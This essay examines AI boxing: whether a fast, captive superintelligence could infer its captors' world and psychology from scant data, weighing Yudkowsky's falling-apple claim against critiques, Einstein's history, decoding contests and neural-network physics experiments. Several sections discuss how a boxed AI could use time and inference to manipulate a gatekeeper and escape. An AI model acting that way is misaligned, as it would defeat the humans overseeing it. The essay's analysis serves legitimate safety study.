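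Another reply in the same discussion describes a war or a business rivalry in which one side gets only four days a year. That side also gets a very secure room for discussing its decisions, but this hardly seems to make up for the other 361 days. The analogy applies to boxes too, since captors are in this position when their captive thinks about a hundred times faster than they do. That ratio is easier to picture than sixty billion to one.

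### How fast AI systems are now

A hundred to one is also closer than a million to one to the speed of present AI. A large language model typically writes several dozen words a second, while a person speaks two or three and writes careful prose at perhaps one every two seconds, so the ratio is somewhere between ten and a few hundred to one. This is only a rough measure of relative thinking speed, though a reasonable one for models that reason by writing out their steps.

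When such models carry out long tasks by themselves, they also spend much of their time waiting for a program to compile, tests to finish, or a person to approve the next step. Their speed helps most in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can often give a result within minutes, and much less in a drug trial, which has to follow patients for months no matter who designed it.

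A conversation with a gatekeeper lies between these cases. The captive can't make the gatekeeper reply any sooner, but it can use every pause. At Vinge's ratio, a one-second pause gives it more than eleven days to prepare its next sentence. At a hundred to one, it gets less than two minutes, which is still longer than most people take to choose their words. If the gatekeeper delays the decision to sleep for eight hours, a captive that keeps running at a hundred to one has 33 days to prepare.

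## Insight: how much can be inferred from little data

A captive with 33 days to prepare its next sentence still needs to know something about the gatekeeper, and it can learn only from what has come through the channel. The claim about insight is that it can learn a lot from very little data. Yudkowsky's boldest example, in *That Alien Message*, is a webcam video of a falling apple. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence, hooked up to a webcam" would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, is a theory of gravity in which matter curves space and time and falling things follow the straightest paths available. Yudkowsky allows that the superintelligence might rank the theory below Newton's mechanics, but says it would still be "under direct consideration". If the superintelligence could see how a blade of grass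 bends, it might guess the theory from the first frame.

### What the claim says

Inventing a theory only means writing it down as a possibility. Ranking it highly means giving it a good share of the probability, and confirming it takes observations it predicts better than its rivals do. Yudkowsky claims the superintelligence would invent relativity, and the words "direct consideration" suggest it would also give the theory some noticeable probability, but he doesn't claim three frames could confirm anything.

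Yudkowsky's supporting reasons are also about invention. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, long before Einstein used it. Mathematicians who had never seen a ball speed up would still have invented calculus, because it helps with problems such as finding the largest value of a quantity. Yudkowsky therefore thinks our own civilisation would come up with relativity if it had ten years to study each frame.

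The third frame matters because it is the first to show acceleration, as with the aliens' grids. But any three heights at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the superintelligence couldn't check that the acceleration is constant until the fourth frame. The LessWrong wiki's summary of the story, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, claims less about the physics, mentioning only "principles on the order of Galilean gravity", though it allows just one or two frames. Two might be enough if the apple's blur in each picture showed its speed.

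### Bits, odds and hypotheses

A reasoner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. The data then count through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one hypothesis makes them than another does:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

If Newton's theory starts as a 1,000 to 1 favourite over Einstein's, and we observe something eight times as probable under Einstein's, the odds fall to 125 to 1. Each factor of two is one bit of evidence, so this observation provides three bits. Data that is equally probable under both theories leaves the odds unchanged, however much of it there is.

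Yudkowsky accepts that one binary digit can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose hypotheses that predict a 1 hold 90 per cent of the probability, and those that predict a 0 hold the other 10 per cent. A 0 would eliminate the 90 per cent, but it has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving. Nine times out of ten, a 1 arrives and eliminates 10 per cent, so the average is 18 per cent. The average reaches half only when the reasoner considers both digits equally likely.

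One commenter on *That Alien Message* asked how much more data a less efficient reasoner would need, and another answered with an example in which one of a billion equally likely hypotheses is true and one bit arrives each day. A reasoner who halves the list every day reaches a single hypothesis in about 30 days, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. One who removes a quarter of the list each day takes about 72 days. (The commenter gave 20 and 49 days, which are roughly right for a million hypotheses.) In the example, the faster reasoner uses the extra time to blow up the slower one's planet. But the slower reasoner needs about 2.4 times as much data however long the list is, so if data are plentiful, inefficiency may only delay the answer.

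Raw data is usually plentiful. A single uncompressed 640-by-480 frame from a 2008 webcam holds more than seven million bits, and thirty well-chosen bits would be enough to solve the example above. Yudkowsky gives two reasons why most of those bits may be useless. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

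### Solomonoff induction

In the early 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to choose the prior. Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gives a program L bits long a starting weight of 2^-L. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The procedure runs every program and discards those whose output disagrees with the data so far. To predict the next bit, it separately adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict a 1 and those that predict a 0.

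If a program L bits long generates the data, the procedure's predictions will accumulate only about L bits of surprise over the whole future. It would soon make almost perfect predictions about a world with short laws and a simple starting state. But it might never determine which laws are true, because the relative weights of two programs that always give the same output never change.

Nobody can build such a reasoner, because some programs never stop running and no general method can identify them all. A program's length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters once enough data have arrived, but it could easily decide the ranking after three frames.

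Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as an upper limit on how much the flickering stars could reveal. He suggests imagining that we simulate every possible universe with simple physics and look for the ones that contain an Earth where the stars flicker in the order observed. Any bit even slightly correlated with some feature of the senders' world would then be evidence about that feature. He adds that carrying this out would create infinitely many sentient beings trapped inside the computations, which "scarcely seems ethical". Dehghani objects to Cliff's plan in "Crystal Nights" for much the same reason.

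He would bet that no superintelligence will ever come close to this ceiling, though not at extreme odds, because he distrusts his ability to set limits on such a mind. The ceiling is also hard to use as support for his sentence about the apple. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory, so in a sense it has relativity under consideration before it receives any data from the webcam. The claim is interesting only if relativity's share of the probability is large enough to matter.

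### Newton against Einstein on one apple

Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by a fraction of about GM/(rc²), or 7 × 10^-10, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, that is about 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. If the webcam's picture covers a metre with a thousand pixels, each pixel spans a millimetre, which is more than a million times too coarse to show the difference.

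A superintelligence could average over many pixels, so suppose it can locate the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each frame would then supply about 3.5 × 10^-11 bits of evidence between the two theories. Gaining a single bit would take nearly 30 billion frames, which would take 30 years to film at 30 frames a second. Even this is generous, because it assumes the superintelligence already knows exactly how strong Newtonian gravity should be in that room. If it has to estimate the strength from the same apple, a very slightly different estimate hides the correction completely.

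The likelihood ratio after three frames of the falling apple is therefore almost exactly 1, so the odds between Newton's theory and Einstein's stay where the prior set them. If relativity takes ten more bits to write down than Newton's theory, it has about a thousandth of Newton's probability, and a mind that can consider thousands of theories at once would include it. If it takes a hundred more bits, the ratio is about one in 10^30. Yudkowsky's sentence could be true in the first case but has no realistic chance of being true in the second.

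Newton's theory has a similar problem, because a webcam could not distinguish it from the shorter rule that everything accelerates downwards at a fixed rate. According to Newton's inverse-square law, gravity gets weaker by about three parts in ten million for each metre of height. That is some 450 times larger than Einstein's correction but still far too small for a webcam to detect. Unless other evidence favours universal gravitation, the shorter rule is the better inference.

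### The physicist's objections

The fullest critique of the claim came in April 2023 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. It attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, namely that three frames of an apple would put Newton's law of gravitation near the top of the list of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make relativity fairly likely. Titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations, so what matters is whether the frames give a mind any reason to believe them. The stronger claim is the relevant one for boxing, because a captive can't do much with a theory it has no reason to prefer to thousands of others.

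The critique grants that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few pictures. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, points near its middle would move further across the picture than points near its edge. Some marks would disappear on one side while new ones appeared on the other. Together, these changes would be good evidence of a solid, three-dimensional object. But the returns diminish quickly, and after twenty frames of steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost no new information. Better equipment doesn't necessarily help, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more than a toy camera would.

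A video of two falling apples might even count against Newton's claim that all masses attract each other, because the apples fall side by side and show no sign of moving together. titotal estimates the attraction between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, but mistakes the force for the acceleration. The force is about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which gives each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^-11 metres per second squared, more than ten times the critique's figure. Each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not a tenth of a nanometre, and in empty space the two would meet after about 30 hours, not five days. The attraction would still be too weak to detect in the video, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force. Filming for longer might not help either, since moving air could push the apples together and look like attraction.

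Experimenters have to isolate such a force to measure it. Henry Cavendish did so in the 1790s with lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate twisting balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Ordinary webcam footage would not happen to show a setup like this.

Many other theories fit a falling apple. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture with about 10^25 times the mass of anything in it, and a centre millions of times further away. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against this. The objection seems too strong, because a short program can produce an enormous planet, and Solomonoff induction penalises the length of a description regardless of the size of what it describes. Someone who had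 already thought of attraction between masses might well guess that there is a large mass below the floor.

Another rival explanation is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. This counts against Newton's explanation, but it is close to the idea that led to general relativity. Sauer (2004) explains in *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* that Einstein started from the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate, and proposed in 1907 that no experiment could distinguish a uniform gravitational field from steady acceleration in empty space. A mind that watched two unequal apples fall together and wondered about spaceships might have the same idea. But Einstein also knew that nothing travels faster than light, and he still needed eight more years to complete the theory.

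The best evidence for relativity over Newton came from astronomical effects that a webcam pointed at an apple would not record. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slightly further round each century than Newton's theory predicts. The difference is about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, though titotal gives it as 38. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers measured by photographing stars during an eclipse.

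The bent blade of grass shows that something pulls downwards and something else resists, but its shape also depends on its density, thickness and stiffness, and on the water pressure in its cells. A picture doesn't reveal any of these separately, so a wide range of forces would fit what it shows.

At the end, titotal reveals that the two pictures in the critique, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics. The programs that drew them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have found either theory operating in the scenes. Similarly, a captive in a simulation box with simplified physics could learn the rules of its own world correctly and still be wrong about its captors' world.

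### Light, texture and the length of a law

Readers of the critique replied that the fall is the least informative thing in the picture, which also shows the apple's shadows, highlights and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. One proposal was to work from these to the laws of electricity and magnetism, then to special relativity, which describes space and time without gravity, and then to Einstein's theory of gravity. An early commenter on *That Alien Message* had listed what could be inferred from a falling rock, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the make-up of the planet and the lamp, and the workings of the camera.

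Some items on the list are realistic. Over a fall of one metre, air resistance holds an apple back by a few millimetres, which is several million times the relativistic correction and which a webcam could detect. But in three frames at 30 frames per second, an apple starting from rest falls only about two centimetres, and the effect of the air is invisible.

Inferring a lamp's chemistry from its light is much harder. A later commenter pointed out that a colour camera records only three numbers per pixel, not the spectrum (how bright the light is at each wavelength). Very different spectra can produce the same three numbers, and the superintelligence wouldn't know which wavelengths the camera's filters let through. Shadows and highlights also fit many theories of light. Human physicists studied both for centuries, with prisms and lenses they could move, and discovered the laws of electromagnetism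 only after experiments with magnets and electric currents.

Another reply concerns the prior. One reader guessed that relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few pictures contain megabytes. In the notation physicists use, Einstein's equation is no longer than Newton's. But that notation abbreviates a great deal, and the equations are very long when written out in full. Someone simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, just a constant downward acceleration.

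But the theory that makes a falling apple easiest to simulate need not be the one with the shortest description. Physicists often admire theories that are short to state and extremely hard to compute. Newton's theory may also look shorter than it is, because people take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols needed to describe it. A mind that already knew special relativity would probably find Einstein's theory of gravity more natural than Newton's, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance. The difference in bits between the two theories therefore depends on what else the reasoner knows, which is very little if it has seen only three frames.

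The law is also only part of the hypothesis. To predict pixels, a program has to specify a planet with an apple near its surface, a light, a lens, a sensor, and how the sensor turns light into numbers. These linking rules take bits too, probably far more than the law does. One participant in the discussion suspected that Solomonoff induction would therefore rank an odd law with simple linking rules above the true law with complicated ones. Another thought a megabyte would be enough for the rules, so a longer video would still have plenty of data to spare. Nobody in the discussion had worked out the actual lengths, and it isn't obvious how to do so.

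If the linking rules do take about a megabyte, three frames from the 2008 webcam hardly contain enough data to support them. Together the frames take up about 2.8 megabytes before compression, and much less afterwards, because each is nearly a copy of the last. A hypothesis has to shorten the description of the pictures by at least as many bits as it takes to write down, or a program that simply lists the pixels will be shorter overall.

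### Ideal and computable reasoners

Even if the critics are wrong and the true law together with its linking rules takes only 300 bits, there are about 2 × 10^90 strings of that length, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Solomonoff induction tries them all because it has infinite computing power. A physical superintelligence would instead have to build rough models of what it sees, notice patterns in them, and look for simpler theories that would produce the same patterns. Human physicists work like this too, and nobody knows how much better the method could get.

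Testing a candidate theory also takes time. Even modest quantum systems are hard to simulate exactly on an ordinary computer, so a mind that guessed the laws of quantum physics might be unable to work out what they imply for the colour of an apple. It would probably reach cruder theories first, because it could check them.

Yudkowsky is right that his fictional physicists fall far short of the theoretical limit, but everyone who will ever exist may fall far short of it too. The limit is how much the data permit anyone to infer, which in the apple's case is very little, and it doesn't show how near a machine could get. An early commenter asked for a proof of concept, and suggested giving an existing approximation of Solomonoff induction a picture of bent grass or three frames of a ball. Yudkowsky replied that with any AI able to play this game, "you either already solved Friendliness, or humans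 are dead flesh walking". (Friendliness was his word for an AI's being safe and well-meaning.) His reply is a reason not to run the test on a superintelligence, but a poor reason not to try it on a weak program, which is what the commenter had in mind.

### Einstein in his armchair

Yudkowsky's main example of learning a great deal from little evidence is Einstein. In *Einstein's Speed* he wrote that Einstein did years of armchair reasoning "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to correct. As far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to check the finished theory.

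Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, corrected Yudkowsky in the comments. Between 1913 and 1915, Einstein took a long detour in which he gave up general covariance, the requirement that the equations of gravity have the same form in every coordinate system. Aaronson said one of the main reasons Einstein went back to it was that his prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky replied, "Correction accepted", and added that Einstein "wasn't even close to being a Bayesian superintelligence".

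Historians have had a good record of the detour since the 1980s, because some of Einstein's working notes survive. *Untying the Knot* (Janssen and Renn, 2004) shows from a notebook he kept in Zurich that he considered the equations of general relativity about three years before he published them. He rejected them because he couldn't see how they would agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak, or how they would conserve energy. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011) says that Einstein came "within a hair's breadth" of the final theory in late 1912. Sauer is more cautious, because Einstein still had to overcome conceptual difficulties before he could accept equations of that kind.

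In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a different theory, known as the *Entwurf* ("outline"). That June, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used it to calculate the motion of Mercury's perihelion. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes their scratch pages. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds a century, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. With the error corrected, the theory accounted for 18 of the missing 43 arcseconds.

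Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and worked on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational, since a result that explained less than half the gap was disappointing but hardly fatal. Einstein also persuaded himself that he had been right to give up general covariance. In his "hole argument", he imagined a region of space and time with no matter in it. Generally covariant equations seemed to allow two different gravitational fields inside the region for the same matter outside it, so he concluded that such equations couldn't determine what would happen. He later decided that the two fields were two descriptions of the same physical situation.

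Einstein abandoned the outline theory in 1915. On 28 November Einstein (1915), in *To Arnold Sommerfeld*, gave a fellow physicist three reasons. The equations failed in a rotating system, they gave 18 arcseconds for the motion of Mercury's perihelion instead of 45, the observed value as he then knew it, and an argument he had thought singled out his equations allowed almost any others. Besso had warned him about rotation two years earlier. By the time of the letter, Einstein had returned to the equations in his notebook, revised them, and derived the full 43 arcseconds. He presented that result on 18 November, a week before the final equations, and in Sauer's account it made his return to general covariance definite. He could work so fast partly because he had done a similar calculation with Besso. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) calls the two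 methods virtually identical, while Janssen and Renn also see important differences.

Aaronson was therefore right that Einstein took a wrong path and that Mercury helped to bring him back. But Einstein had known about the 18 arcseconds since 1913 and hadn't changed his mind because of them alone. His other two reasons for abandoning the theory were faults he could find without astronomical observations. No new measurement arrived in between, so Yudkowsky was partly right that Einstein got much further than his contemporaries with data they also had, though he was wrong that Einstein made no serious mistakes.

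Einstein was also lucky. Another commenter on *Einstein's Speed* noted that his early prediction for the bending of starlight was wrong, and that the expeditions sent to measure it all failed until he had corrected the figure. Einstein himself also contributed to the legend of pure thought. Janssen and Renn argue that he found his way back mainly by working on the physical requirements of the old theory, then presented the result as a triumph of mathematical elegance, and soon remembered it that way.

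Yudkowsky's explanation that the known laws had given Einstein an unusually good prior is sensible, but it makes Einstein a weak precedent for the superintelligence with the webcam. Einstein knew that Newton's law was very nearly right across the solar system, that light has a fixed speed, and that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate. Each of these facts summarised a great many measurements, whereas the superintelligence has three pictures. In 1912 Einstein also directly considered the right equations, as Yudkowsky says the superintelligence would, but rejected them.

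### What a captive needs to know

To escape, a captive needs to know who is holding it, what they want, and what they would believe, but it doesn't need general relativity. One commenter on *That Alien Message* doubted that a video of a falling rock could reveal any of this, since any number of alien species might have filmed the same rock. Another commenter, who had listed the clues in the video, replied that some of them concern whoever filmed it. Three colour channels suggest eyes with three kinds of colour receptor, and the choice to send pictures suggests that the senders use sight instead of sonar. The first commenter agreed that such clues narrow the possibilities a little, but pointed out that creatures with three-colour vision could have almost any psychology.

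The doubter seems right about the rock, and the point also applies to Yudkowsky's story, in which humanity begins to guess how the aliens think only after thousands of years of pictures.

Writing is a much richer source. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit once the reader has allowed for what is predictable. A page of 3,000 letters would then hold about 3,000 bits. That is far fewer than a webcam frame holds, but many of those bits depend on what the writer knows and wants, because people choose their words for reasons. A gatekeeper who types for two hours at 40 words a minute sends the captive about eight such pages.

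## Decoding contests and experiments with AI

Yudkowsky invented the data and the solution for "That Alien Message", so his characters were almost certain to decode it. Since 2022, people have tried to decode files and signals whose makers withheld the solution, and researchers have run related tests on AI systems. None of these efforts reproduces the story, but they provide evidence for or against several steps in it.

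### An argument about unknown files

In June 2022, readers of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's essays, argued about the falling apple. One had come to think it absurd that a superintelligence could work out the laws of physics from a frame of video. Another replied that this seemed barely superhuman, and that a fairly clever programmer with enough time could manage the first few steps. Someone given a picture as a bare string of numbers could find the length of a row, as Yudkowsky's decoders do. They could then guess that the grid shows a three-dimensional scene and test the guess by writing a ray tracer, a program that draws a scene by following rays of light. Writing one takes geometry but no physics, and one working ray tracer has only 35 lines of code.

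Critics answered that people think of ray tracers because they already live among light and solid objects. A mind without that experience would have to find the program by searching. A very compact ray tracer is about 64 bytes long. If every atom in the universe tested one program each nanosecond for a hundred billion years, the search would reach only programs of about 45 bytes. But the defender had always meant a guided search, in which a patient alien would think up perhaps a million things that a grid of numbers could represent and then refine the promising ones. The two sides ultimately disagreed about whether the alien's list would include "a flat picture of a space with more dimensions". In Yudkowsky's story, people do think of this, but they already have cameras.

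The two sides also argued about the difference between structure and meaning. If a pressure gauge on the Hubble Space Telescope records zero every second for two weeks, the result is a file of 1,209,600 zeros, which anyone can describe perfectly without knowing that it concerns pressure or a telescope. One sceptic pointed out that engineers who work out an undocumented file format nearly always have the software that reads or writes it. They can rule out wrong guesses by changing one thing and seeing what happens, which someone who only receives data can't do.

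Much of the argument was about compressed and proprietary formats, which hide the rows and columns of a picture. This matters less for AI boxing because, as one reader noted, developers who want an AI to learn from images give it plain colour values, which are easier to learn from than compressed ones.

### A file that took two days

At the end of the month, another reader turned the dispute into a contest. In its backstory, a friend at NASA has emailed you a file with no explanation. Readers had two weeks to work out together how the file had been produced, ideally by writing a short program that would reproduce it, and they solved it in two days.

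They began with the raw bits. When they cut the file into blocks of 64, each bit had a 68 per cent chance of matching the bit at the same place in the previous block, which suggested that the blocks were real units. In addition, every eighth byte took one of only four values. Somebody then read each block as a double-precision floating-point number, a standard format in which computers store fractions, and every result lay between −4 and 4.2. (One byte of this format holds the sign and rough size of the number, which explains the four values.) The list began with suspiciously tidy numbers:

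1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, …

Readers noticed pairs of numbers that differed only in sign. They also found that numbers tended to be related to others about 73 per cent as far into the file, so the process was apparently reading its own earlier output. The reader who finished the job saw that some numbers were exactly half of an earlier one, as 0.65 is half of 1.3, and then found the rest of the rule. The process takes the next two numbers it hasn't used, x and y, and adds three new ones to the end of the list:

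(x, y) → (xy + 1, x − y, y − x)

If x or y is more than 2 away from zero, the process adds only x/2 and moves along by one number instead of two. It starts with 1.3 and 2.1. Since 2.1 is too large, it adds 0.65. It then moves to 2.1 and adds 1.05. After that, −0.5 and 0.65 give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. A program of fewer than twenty lines reproduced all 2,095 numbers exactly.

This was a success for the part of the story in which people find order in unexplained bits, and it took about a thirtieth as much data as Yudkowsky's first grid contains. But the contest was easier than the task in the story in two ways. The numbers were in a standard human format that any programmer could try. (Some readers resisted this idea despite the evidence, because aliens wouldn't use such a format, and the organiser later regretted choosing it.) The file also recorded, without noise, every number the process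 had ever produced. Solvers had no wider world to infer from the numbers, whereas Yudkowsky's grid shows one moment of a world that is mostly out of view. The organiser admitted that the puzzle was a little too easy but still counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence.

### Two harder files

In *Challenge*, the same organiser soon posted a much harder file. The program that produced it was about as short as the previous one and used only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. The organiser expected nobody to solve it, and partly wanted to show how bad people are at working out even simple programs from their output. By May 2024 nobody had posted a solution in the discussion. That may partly reflect a lack of interest rather than the puzzle's difficulty, because one reader had warned at the start that people had probably used up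 their enthusiasm on the first puzzle.

Solomonoff induction would give two programs of similar length similar starting weights. For people the two files were very different, because partial discoveries had helped them with the first. Readers who found the 64-bit blocks could tell that they were on the right track before they knew anything about the rule, and each number was a simple function of one or two earlier ones. In a program that runs for ten minutes, many intermediate steps can obscure such relations. A real mind therefore can't always find a simple explanation, even if an ideal reasoner would.

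The sceptic who had brought up undocumented formats also made a file from a photograph of a bismuth crystal. It kept only one colour value for each pixel, as the sensor in a digital camera does. The sceptic stretched each value to 24 bits, added random noise, and divided the result into groups of seven bits, with six for data and one for checking errors. This did little to hide the picture, because readers could assume the wrong number of bits, skip most of the data, and still get a recognisable grey image. One reader worked out the rest of the format, including the range of the noise.

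The photograph also tested a prediction by the defender of the falling apple, who had expected that the best way to compress such a file would be to describe the object and the light falling on it, then add a table of corrections. Compressing the picture well would then have required understanding the scene. The prediction did not hold for this photograph. After the reader tidied up the data, the best general-purpose compressor got the file down to 713,248 bytes, and a method designed for this particular file saved only about 800 more. Roughly 465,000 of those bytes were needed for the random noise, which contains nothing to understand. The reader thought that with dozens or hundreds of photographs from different angles, a model of the crystal might start to save more bytes than it took up.

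People found the picture quickly, but nobody solved the separate problem of getting from one picture to a compact theory of what it showed. Yudkowsky's story covers that same step with the words "Years pass."

### A signal from Mars orbit

On 24 May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent Earth a mock alien message. The media artist Daniela de Paulis had created it with a programmer and an astronomer for a project called *A Sign in Space*, and only the three of them knew what it meant. According to the European Space Agency's page *Alien signal decoded* (2024), about 5,000 volunteers working online extracted the message from the radio recording in ten days. Deciphering its meaning took until 7 June 2024.

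Extracting the message was mostly an engineering task. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes how volunteers started with 4.8 gigabytes of numbers recording the radio wave. They knew exactly when the signal had arrived, which they wouldn't with real aliens, and they spotted an unusually large packet of data by comparing the signal with the spacecraft's earlier transmissions. The packet contained an 8.2-kilobyte image of five clusters of white dots on a black background.

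The volunteers then got stuck. They read the dots as a star map, Morse code, Braille and origami, and by the summer of 2023 they were pursuing about thirty ideas. De Paulis thought they were pursuing too many to explore any one fully. Two early suggestions, cellular automata and molecules, were correct, but nobody found the right automaton for another year.

Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, found it with the encouragement of his daughter Keli. De Paulis published his explanation in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*. The automaton divides the image into blocks of two by two cells. If a block contains exactly one dot, the dot moves a quarter turn anticlockwise. All other blocks stay unchanged. In automata of this type, the blocks then shift by one cell and the rule applies again. After 6,625 steps, the dots form diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, for a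 single step before the diagrams start to break up. Groups of 1, 6, 7 and 8 dots stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, after their atomic numbers.

This is almost certainly the right reading, since hundreds of scattered dots are unlikely to form five correct molecules by chance. But as with the unsolved file, people who were close to the answer had almost no sign that they were making progress. Someone who had the right rule but stopped after 6,000 steps would have seen only more dots.

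The decoders had several advantages over anyone facing a real alien message. Humans had written their message for other humans to read, its header contained instructions, and the solution relied on chemistry that both sides knew. Even so, ESA says the five amino acids are only the ingredients and leaves their meaning open. In an older test, the astronomer Frank Drake gave his colleagues a message to interpret for fun, and Scientific American reports that none of them managed it. He had composed the message, which was 1,679 binary digits long, in 1974 for the Arecibo telescope to send into space.

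Yudkowsky could reasonably say that his civilisation would have done better, since it is brighter than ours and has decades to work. The year the decoding took should not reassure a slow captor either, because at Vinge's ratio a captive's year lasts about half a minute for the captor.

### Orbits without Newton

Human decoders always use what they already know about pictures and chemistry. A neural network trained only on numbers has no such knowledge, so it is a cleaner test of what can be learned from data alone. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned to predict the motion of planets has also learned Newton's law of gravity.

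The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on these records to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

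Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to report the force on each planet. A network that had found Newton's law would need few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. A planet's own mass leaves almost no trace in its orbit, so they also provided the true force at two moments in each test system. Finally, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to see what law the network's answers followed. The true law is

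F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They tried five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance at all. As a check, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

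The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that work for orbits and nothing else. Yudkowsky's physicists trust a theory that predicts rows it wasn't built on, but this network would have passed that kind of test easily.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

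In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

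This network predicted orbits well by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described the shape of orbits before Newton explained them. Liu and colleagues then limited its input to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's mechanics needs. With this change, they could read the force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a network given a hundred positions.

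So an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces, and the earlier failure was not a general limit of such networks. But this task was easier because every simulated sun had the same mass. The researchers also knew which law they were looking for, and so which restriction would help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't output an equation and that someone has to know what to look for inside it. A captive studying an unknown world would have to guess the right restriction, and might not know from good predictions that it had succeeded, since the network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better than the one that represented forces.

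However, a captive might not need the underlying law. Rules of thumb about how gatekeepers usually behave could be enough to predict an ordinary conversation. They would be less reliable for getting a gatekeeper to do something no gatekeeper has done before, because such rules tend to fail in unfamiliar cases.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test much closer to Yudkowsky's example of Einstein. The test is whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) mentions this question as one reason to build "vintage" language models, which learn only from old texts.

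Such a model would get far more than three frames of an apple. It would have a library that included descriptions of Mercury's orbit and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. By 1911 Einstein had also published his idea that gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration and a first calculation of how gravity bends light. A model that read German would therefore start with a large part of Einstein's insight. A cutoff of 1906 would better test whether it could reach that insight itself.

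Nobody has yet reported a model that passes the test. The model talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. It can't be used for the test because its texts run to the end of 1930. Levine and colleagues did, however, test how vintage models handle something entirely new to them. They showed the models a few short programs in the modern language Python and asked them to write others, allowing a hundred attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, and results improved slowly with model size, but every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In one of the best answers, a model was given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it changed a plus to a minus to make a function that moves each letter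 back.

The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model with an even earlier cutoff. It was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on more physics, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Its task was to explain why the physics in its training data could not account for observations such as radioactive decay or the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on its physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The task is easier than what Einstein did, because somebody gives the model the puzzling observation and tells it that there is a contradiction. Rewards can also pass on modern knowledge, since whoever designs them knows which explanations turned out to be right.

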